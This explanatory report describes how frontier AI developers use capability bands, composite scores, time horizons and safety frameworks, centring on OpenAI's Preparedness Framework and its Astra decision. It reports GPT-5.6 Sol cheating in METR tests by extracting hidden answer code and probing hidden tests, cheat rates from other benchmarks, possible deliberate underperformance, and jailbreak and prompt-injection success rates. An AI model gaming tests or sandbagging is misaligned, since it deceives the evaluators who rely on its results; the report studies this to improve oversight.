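# Composite scores and capability bands in frontier AI release decisions

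## How test results become a release decision

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and increasingly during training. The tests usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Developers then use the results to decide whether to release the model normally, release it gradually, test it further, or hold it back. Most large developers do this with capability bands, which are named ranges of capability, such as High or Critical, each with a set response. Others compute a composite score, which combines several measurements into one number or rating.

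OpenAI's decision about Astra, an unreleased model, in August 2026 is a typical example. Over a few days, the company ran internal evaluations of the model and gathered expert assessments. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its top band for cyberattack. Earlier models had reached only High, the band below. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), planned to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. The company did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

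The August wording means that OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had the capabilities that define Critical. OpenAI had not found that Astra had them, but it treated the uncertainty as enough reason to act.

### Where the bands come from

OpenAI's bands are part of its Preparedness Framework. This is a frontier AI safety framework, a document in which a developer writes down in advance what it will test for and how it will respond to the results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, and OpenAI published a beta version of its framework in December.

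The idea spread through the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the UK Government's voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework setting its own thresholds for when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated. The companies also promised, in the words of the UK Government press release, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

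Companies were slow to publish safety frameworks. Four had one in September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By December 2025, METR counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and four more companies had joined the Seoul signatories. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed no framework for six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Publication was voluntary at first, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework.

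### From a threat to a threshold

The process begins with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could contribute to a disaster, including who would use it, what they would attempt, and what stops them today. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets bands for a capability only if it can identify a plausible path from that capability to severe harm and can measure progress along that path. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

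These criteria determine which capabilities have bands before anyone runs a test. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement meet them. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI moved persuasion to its usage rules and misuse investigations, so no persuasion score can place a model in High or Critical.

The developer derives a threshold from the threat model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares the main kinds of threshold in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Which kind a developer chooses depends largely on what it can measure.

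A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations. Compute is the only threshold measure that a developer can estimate before training starts. It is also the least reliable indicator of danger, because better algorithms let a smaller training run produce the same abilities, and a large model may have only harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum would use compute at most as a first filter to select models for closer examination.

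A capability threshold separates two bands by what a model can do. OpenAI's threshold for High in biology, for example, is that the model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Developers measure this by testing the model alone or with people using it. Capability thresholds are the most common kind mainly because these tests, though hard to build, are possible. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared have them.

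A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators work this way when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have decades of accident data. For AI somebody has to estimate the harm with a model of the threat. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do so by multiplying three quantities for each route of attack:

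expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without the AI model and add up the differences over all routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs its victims $5 million. Expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, expected harm rises to $300 million a year, so the model has added $200 million.

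The calculation also includes a factor for how the developer releases the model, which Anterola and colleagues set at 1 for a public interface. The factor is lower for vetted access. It can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its protections. If vetted access has a factor of 0.1, the added harm in the example falls to $20 million. Under a limit of $100 million, the model is then too dangerous for the public but acceptable for vetted customers, even though its abilities are the same. A capability threshold doesn't reflect that difference, so the developer has to account for it later, when choosing a response. The calculation's main weakness is its inputs. Anterola and colleagues describe their parameter values as illustrative priors, and for biology they find the evidence too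 limited to support any number.

Actual frameworks do not always separate risk thresholds from capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025 refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is close to a risk threshold, whereas OpenAI's High threshold refers only to what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Meta instead starts with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, writes scenarios that lead to them, and asks whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

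### What counts as evidence

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help a terrorist, so developers rely on indirect tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the Frontier Model Forum, describes three types, each more expensive and more realistic than the last.

The easiest method is a relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with an earlier one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one the developer has already judged safe to release without special protections, it is presumably safe too. If it scores about the same as a model that the developer released with certain safeguards, the same safeguards should be enough. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft of a model, such as classifiers, access controls, monitoring and security. With automated benchmarks, the comparison takes days. The inference is good for models well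 behind the frontier but poor near a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark may correspond to a large gain in practice. It doesn't help with a model that is plainly better than all its predecessors, which is the case people worry about most.

A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts believe attackers need and currently lack. If novices fail to make biological weapons chiefly because they cannot carry out laboratory procedures, the assessment tests whether the model can get them through those procedures. Developers often use expert performance as the benchmark and conclude that the bottleneck holds if a novice working with the model still does far worse than an expert. This is a rule-out test, meaning that developers take a model's failure as showing that it lacks a dangerous capability. Success does not establish that the model is dangerous, because it removes only one of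 several obstacles. Failure clears the model provided that the experts picked a real bottleneck, which is a serious caveat. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model that fails a test of devising new threats may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested, and that an attacker may combine two models, each of which succeeds where the other fails.

The most realistic evidence comes from what the Forum calls threat simulation. For misuse by people, this is usually an uplift study, which measures how much further a person gets with the model than with the tools already available. Researchers give one group of novices the model and a control group ordinary online resources, assign both groups a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and compare success rates. For cyberattacks, they may instead test whether the model can complete an attack alone in a test network. Such studies are too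 expensive to repeat for every release. Null results need careful interpretation because a trial with few participants can miss a real effect. Organisers also introduce a bias that is easy to overlook when they give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find.

In principle, a developer goes through these in order of cost and stops at the first that clears the model, but the Forum expects them to overlap in practice.

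Test results depend on elicitation, the effort made to get a model's best performance through tools, prompting or further training. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a weapons test whatever its ability, and an attacker may get round the refusals. Testers therefore often use a version that seldom refuses, give it the software tools an attacker would have, and leave a margin for techniques that outsiders will discover after release. The effort needed depends on which attacker the testers have in mind. A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's policy for that case is to find a way of testing that overcomes the underperformance, or else to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

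### Combining the results

By this stage the developer has many results, often of different kinds, and needs a combining rule, the rule that turns several sub-scores into one result. "Passing" a test here means that the model managed the dangerous task. The main rules are these:

- Highest score: the worst result in any domain becomes the overall rating, whatever the others are.
- Any one test passed: a single success puts the model over the line.
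- All tests passed: the model crosses the line only if it succeeds at everything on the list.
- Sum or weighted average: points from the different tests add up, so that a weak result in one place can offset a strong one elsewhere.
- Gate: the model must pass one particular sub-score before the others count at all.
- Expert judgement over the whole record: people read all the evidence and decide, with no formula.

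Each rule fits attacks with a particular structure. An attack with five consecutive phases fails if any phase fails, so if each phase succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds only about a third of the time. An attacker who can get into a network either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw needs only one of the two to work. Anterola and colleagues use both rules in a single calculation, then add up the harm from separate routes of attack.

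The Astra decision also mixed rules. A model is rated Critical in cyberattack if it meets either of two conditions, which is the any-one rule. Roughly, it must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or to plan and carry out a novel attack from a high-level goal. The any-one rule is strict, but OpenAI had discretion in applying it because there was no fixed score for meeting a condition. It ran benchmarks, had experts test the model on hardened software, and judged the evidence as a whole.

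### Responses and who signs off

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the link between a capability band and the developer's response as an "if-then commitment", in which the developer takes a stated action if a model reaches a stated level. Some developers also set an alert threshold below a capability threshold, and reaching it triggers closer testing or preparation.

The mildest response is more testing, above all red-teaming, in which people or models try to make a system or its safeguards fail. A stronger response is to limit who gets the model. In a staged rollout, the developer first releases it to a small or vetted group and widens access later if conditions are met, perhaps with caps on use or with the riskiest functions switched off for most customers. The developer can also delay release until its safeguards are ready. Limits on access don't stop a thief who copies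 the weights, so the developer may also need stronger security, possibly long before release. It may restrict use of the model inside the company too. The most severe response is to stop development.

Frameworks vary more in their most severe measures. All twelve that METR compared include deployment safeguards and eleven include protection of the weights, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. OpenAI's framework is among the eight, and its 2025 text requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's actions in August 2026 were more selective. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident, and kept its largest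 planned run on hold while smaller-scale work continued.

Once safeguards are in place, developers evaluate what risk remains rather than what the model can do. They use either a further assessment or a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Someone must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers keep their testers apart from the teams that build the model, and that some also separate the testers from those who make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but has no veto. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

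Outside reviewers find this last step the hardest to examine. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would decide, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, lists unclear decision authority among the remaining gaps in some updated frameworks.

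Sign-off is also starting to happen in stages rather than once, just before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must clear before it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. By then, the company was holding back GPT‑6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

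## Single scores for general capability

Some measures reduce a model's results on many tests to one number for its general capability. Two widely used examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, and METR's time horizon. Neither measures danger directly. Developers and evaluators use them to compare a new model with earlier ones, which helps them decide how closely to examine it.

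### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. Comparing models this way is awkward because developers don't all run the same benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with both problems by putting models and benchmarks on a common scale. Their formula is:

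score = σ(α × (C − D))

The score is the share of the benchmark that a model is expected to get right. C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%.

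Ho and colleagues set the zero point of the scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark from 2019, and set that benchmark's slope to 1. They estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it predicts about 3% for GPT-4 and 65% for GPT-5. The same gap in capability therefore produces a difference of 10 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 62 on the hard one.

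Only the scores are known at the start, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is harder, and the computer can then place a model tested only on the second on the same scale. A score of 60% on a hard benchmark therefore counts for more than 60% on an easy one, which would not be the case in a simple average.

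Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and a ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on it. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167, the highest score at that time. Epoch AI acknowledges that the number has no meaning by itself, but it can be compared with other scores. Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 is slightly smaller than GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

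### METR's time horizon

METR's measure uses a more familiar unit, human working time. METR gives a model software tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's length by how long they took. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can run. A model may take minutes to finish a task that takes a person all day.

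The calculation uses the same S-shaped curve, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is a slope that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are base 2, so each doubling of the task's length counts as one step. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6, both invented numbers. It succeeds at eight-hour tasks half the time and at two-hour tasks, which are two doublings shorter, 77% of the time. It reaches 80% on tasks of about 1.6 hours. The same model can therefore have a horizon of eight hours or of less than two, depending on the success rate the evaluator chooses.

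The index and the time horizon rise together. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Epoch AI reports that five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. Agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated tests.

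METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out a year later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This second-hand account gives no uncertainty range.

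### How to count cheating

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a time horizon can depend on the scoring rules. METR (2026) tested the model in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

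METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column of the table compares each result with a hypothetical policy that requires stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Imaginary line at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not reached |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Crossed |
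| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – | Crossed |

Every row describes the same model and the same test runs. Before anyone could apply the policy, it would have to specify how to count cheating and which part of the confidence interval matters. If the company acted on the upper end, to be cautious, Sol would reach the threshold even under the standard method, but if it acted only on the lower end, Sol would stay below the threshold even after METR discarded the cheating.

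None of these conventions is obviously correct. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Finding a loophole does take skill, however, and in cyberattack evaluations that skill is part of what evaluators want to measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

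METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement and relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the standard figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which fits that conclusion. METR had similarly used the horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as one of several reasons to consider the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

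### Saturation and revised scores

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish them. Harder benchmarks take longer to saturate. GPT-5 mini, with an index value of 142, scored 19% on FrontierMath but 78% on the much easier OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a school mathematics competition, which left little room to measure stronger models on OTIS Mock AIME.

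Combining benchmarks makes it possible to compare models across many years, but it works less well for the newest ones. Few models do well on a new, hard benchmark, so there is little data for estimating its difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for such benchmarks are probably too high, and they report much larger uncertainty for them. Release decisions mostly concern models at this end of the scale.

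METR has the same problem with long tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, though the model had not changed. METR attributes such revisions mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

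Epoch AI's values also change after publication. Each new result goes into a calculation that covers all the models, so a model's value may shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI may also change the models that fix the scale. These shifts are small, but leading models' values are also close together. In Ho and colleagues' data, the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is roughly four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace of 0.55 units a year. A model just below a fixed threshold could cross it after a recalculation.

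The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two about doubles its weight, although the questions are the same. A rule that used the index would therefore need to name a version, and probably a list of benchmarks.

### Uneven abilities

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The formula is still a fairly good approximation, accounting on average for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

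Specialised models are a more serious problem for safety. Epoch AI warns that they may get low index values despite being very capable in their own field. A biology model that is weak at mathematics and programming could have an unremarkable overall score and still help someone make a pathogen.

Epoch AI now also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall performs on mathematics benchmarks like a typical model with an overall score of 160. The cyber index includes many tests that the general index leaves out, so it is a better starting point for decisions about cyberattack risk, although it still combines several skills into one number.

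Time horizons are based mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and models may be worse at work that requires judgement. METR tested this in its November update by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

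Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of research tasks that models can do in practice. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, a rule based on METR's horizon would trigger warnings about automated AI research too early. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, because it is usually easy to check whether an attack has worked.

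### Reporting the results separately

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website that the AI safety company launched in December 2026, reports results from 17 benchmarks separately instead of combining them into a single score. The benchmarks test how well a model's safeguards withstand attack and how the model behaves while working for a user, rather than its general capability.

Averaging the failure rates of Gemini 4 Neon, a Google DeepMind model, would hide where it fails. Attackers got past its chemical weapons safeguards in 5.7% of single attempts and its biological weapons safeguards in 6.2%. It cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. These three rates average 6.6%. A hypothetical model with perfect weapons safeguards that cheated in 20% of runs would average 6.7%. Google DeepMind might want to strengthen Neon's weapons safeguards, whereas the hypothetical model would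 need closer supervision when it works as an agent.

Averaging would also mix different units. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time through prompt injection, in which they hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads. That figure covers up to 15 attacks, while the 2.9% rate at which attackers broke the biological safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra covers a single attempt. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 2.9% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 36% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this only illustrates how far apart the two figures are.

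Not all models have results for the same tests. Gray Swan lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon, so their averages would be based on different tests.

Separate results still depend on who designed the test. Gray Swan found that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports a rate of 11% for the same model on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. If a developer set its limit at 10%, the model would pass Gray Swan's test but fail CheatBench.

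### Benchmarks as a first screen

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. It uses several benchmark scores without combining them. The developer chooses general benchmarks, such as MMLU for exam-style knowledge or HumanEval for short programs, and sets a cut-off for each. METR leaves the cut-offs blank but wants them set conservatively, below the best results of early 2024. A model counts as below the general threshold only if it scores under every cut-off.

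Suppose a developer chooses cut-offs of 80% for MMLU, 70% for the mathematics benchmark MATH and 85% for HumanEval, and its new model scores 76%, 72% and 80%. The model's average score is 76% and the average cut-off is about 78%, so a rule based on averages would put it below the threshold. Under METR's rule, the model has reached the threshold because its MATH score is above the cut-off.

If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must test it more closely. Under the template, a similar list of cut-offs on benchmarks related to weapons, cyberattack and AI research can also trigger this testing, as can special training on chemical or biological data. The developer then runs tests meant to rule out the dangerous capabilities, making a serious effort to elicit them.

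The screen works as an alert threshold. A high score shows only that a model is no longer far behind the frontier of early 2024, which is true of many models that nobody considers dangerous. It cannot show that the model is dangerous, because building a weapon takes more than exam knowledge and the ability to write short programs.

A low score does not establish safety either. If a model meets all the conditions, the template lets a developer state that it believes the model is safe with respect to catastrophic risk. But that belief depends on a comparison with models from early 2024, and on the assumption that a model with weak general abilities has no unusual dangerous ones. Specialised training can make that assumption false, which is presumably why METR added the condition about chemical and biological data. Poor elicitation can also produce a low score. METR describes simple benchmarks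 as "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities".

### Rules that use an index

No law or company framework appears to require action when a model reaches a particular score on the Epoch Capabilities Index or a particular time horizon. The closest case is Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, but that threshold concerns how fast capability rises rather than its level. Laws that use a general number usually use training compute.

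METR studied Anthropic's progress from August to October 2026 with access to internal data. It estimated that capabilities on the company's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

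Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added many internal benchmarks, so its values are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation. Outsiders would struggle to check Anthropic's values.

A rule about speed also needs a reliable way to detect acceleration. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the simulated pace had not changed, and they recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation. When they applied it to real models, they found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of their detection threshold of two.

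## OpenAI's High and Critical levels and the rollout of GPT-6 Astra

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates each model separately in the fields where it fears severe harm, and each rating requires its own safeguards. It does not use a general index to decide whether to release a model. The consequences of a rating have changed since 2023. Under the first version of the framework, OpenAI could not release a model that was still rated High after safeguards had been added. In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical, to paying ChatGPT users.

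### The scorecard of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* covered four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In each category, OpenAI placed a model in one of four bands (Low, Medium, High or Critical), once without its safeguards and once with them, and recorded both results on a scorecard.

The highest category score became the overall score. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its overall score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower. A model that scored High in one category and Low in the other three was High overall, so OpenAI could keep developing it but couldn't deploy it.

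*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on this version, praises the highest-score rule and the separate limits for deployment and training. It also warns that no small team of testers can get as much out of a model as the public will after release, so the thresholds need a margin.

In 2024, OpenAI applied the scorecard to GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text. According to the model's system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a new release, GPT-4o solved 19% of hacking challenges at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. It also failed all 100 trials of a test of whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help. OpenAI rated it Low in cybersecurity, autonomy and weapons.

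GPT-4o scored slightly higher on persuasion. Its political messages were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated the model borderline Medium. That rating made GPT-4o Medium overall, the highest score at which OpenAI could release it. OpenAI has since stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, so the one category that raised GPT-4o's score would no longer count.

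### What version 2 changed

In April 2025, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels because it had not used them in running the process. The two remaining thresholds are High, for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for capabilities that create a new kind of threat.

Version 2 also has no overall score. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that OpenAI treated all three models in the family (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but found that none reached High in AI self-improvement. The old rule would have given each model an overall rating of High, but under version 2 OpenAI chose safeguards to suit each model's profile.

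OpenAI also stopped giving models a second score with their safeguards in place. It had produced that score by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls flawed. Refusals can hide an ability that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around them, would expose. OpenAI now writes a Capabilities Report on what the model can do when it rarely refuses, and a Safeguards Report on how someone could still cause severe harm, how well each protection works, and how much risk remains.

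Version 2 introduced the five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks the capability behind it. Nuclear and radiological weapons no longer have bands, because OpenAI believes nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. OpenAI also split up autonomy, making AI self-improvement a tracked category and moving other forms of autonomy to Research Categories, which it studies but does not band. A model is High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

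A new clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in a field if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards on one model achieve less when an unprotected model of similar ability is already available. But the presence of such a model also makes the clause's limits easier to meet, because a second dangerous model adds less to the total risk and a developer with very weak safeguards is easy to outdo. The least careful company could therefore influence how careful OpenAI has to be. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September 2026 announcements about Astra.

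In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). According to the document, the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. The capability levels still come from the Preparedness Framework.

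### High and Critical in cybersecurity

The table summarises the two cyber bands in version 2. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and an exploit is a working method of attacking a system through a flaw. Misalignment means a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend.

| Band | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
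|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Strong security for the model; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified controls that meet a Critical standard |

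For the High level, OpenAI lists three claims that could show that malicious users are under control. The first is that the model is robust, so users cannot extract dangerous help. The second is that monitoring catches malicious users before they do unacceptable harm, and the third is that OpenAI gives access only to people it trusts. Each claim has its own tests, such as how much effort red-teamers need to find a jailbreak and how quickly OpenAI can fix it. OpenAI lists similar claims for misalignment, for example that the model reliably follows instructions or that it cannot act outside a closed system.

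Version 2 has no corresponding list for Critical. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026, it again promised to develop the framework further. However, it does not appear to have published a version 3, and it used the 2025 definition when it classified Astra two weeks later. The nearest thing to a Critical standard is the set of controls OpenAI described in its announcements about Astra.

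### How OpenAI decides on a level

The assessment starts with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that indicates the model may have reached the High or Critical level. OpenAI treats the best performance its testers obtain as a lower bound on the model's ability, which partly addresses the objection that outsiders will get better performance from the model than the testers did.

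The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. If the model is below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it is not High or Critical. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations. The group can also conclude that the model has crossed the threshold. The indicative score is closer to an alert than to a pass mark, because the final judgement covers all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are.

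After the capability assessment, the group considers the Safeguards Report and recommends release, further tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who has the final say within the group. The board can reverse a decision, but the group's members still owe their positions to the leaders they advise.

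OpenAI has often assigned a model a level without proof that the model met that level's definition. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports the same decision for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

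Treating a model as High as a precaution makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If OpenAI wrongly treats a model as High, it spends money on unnecessary safeguards and refuses some harmless requests, but if it wrongly treats the model as safe, it may release a dangerous tool without protection. However, outsiders learn little about the model from a precautionary High rating, which may mean that OpenAI found the capability or only that it could not rule it out. Precaution is also more disruptive at Critical, where the prescribed response can include a halt to development.

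OpenAI publishes test results and its reasons for a release, but the framework contains no figures for the indicative thresholds and no rule for weighing a benchmark against an expert's opinion. It also does not commit the company to publishing the advisory group's recommendation, though employees may ask for a summary. The announcements of 7 August and 1 September do not mention the group, so readers cannot tell what it advised about Astra or whether its members agreed.

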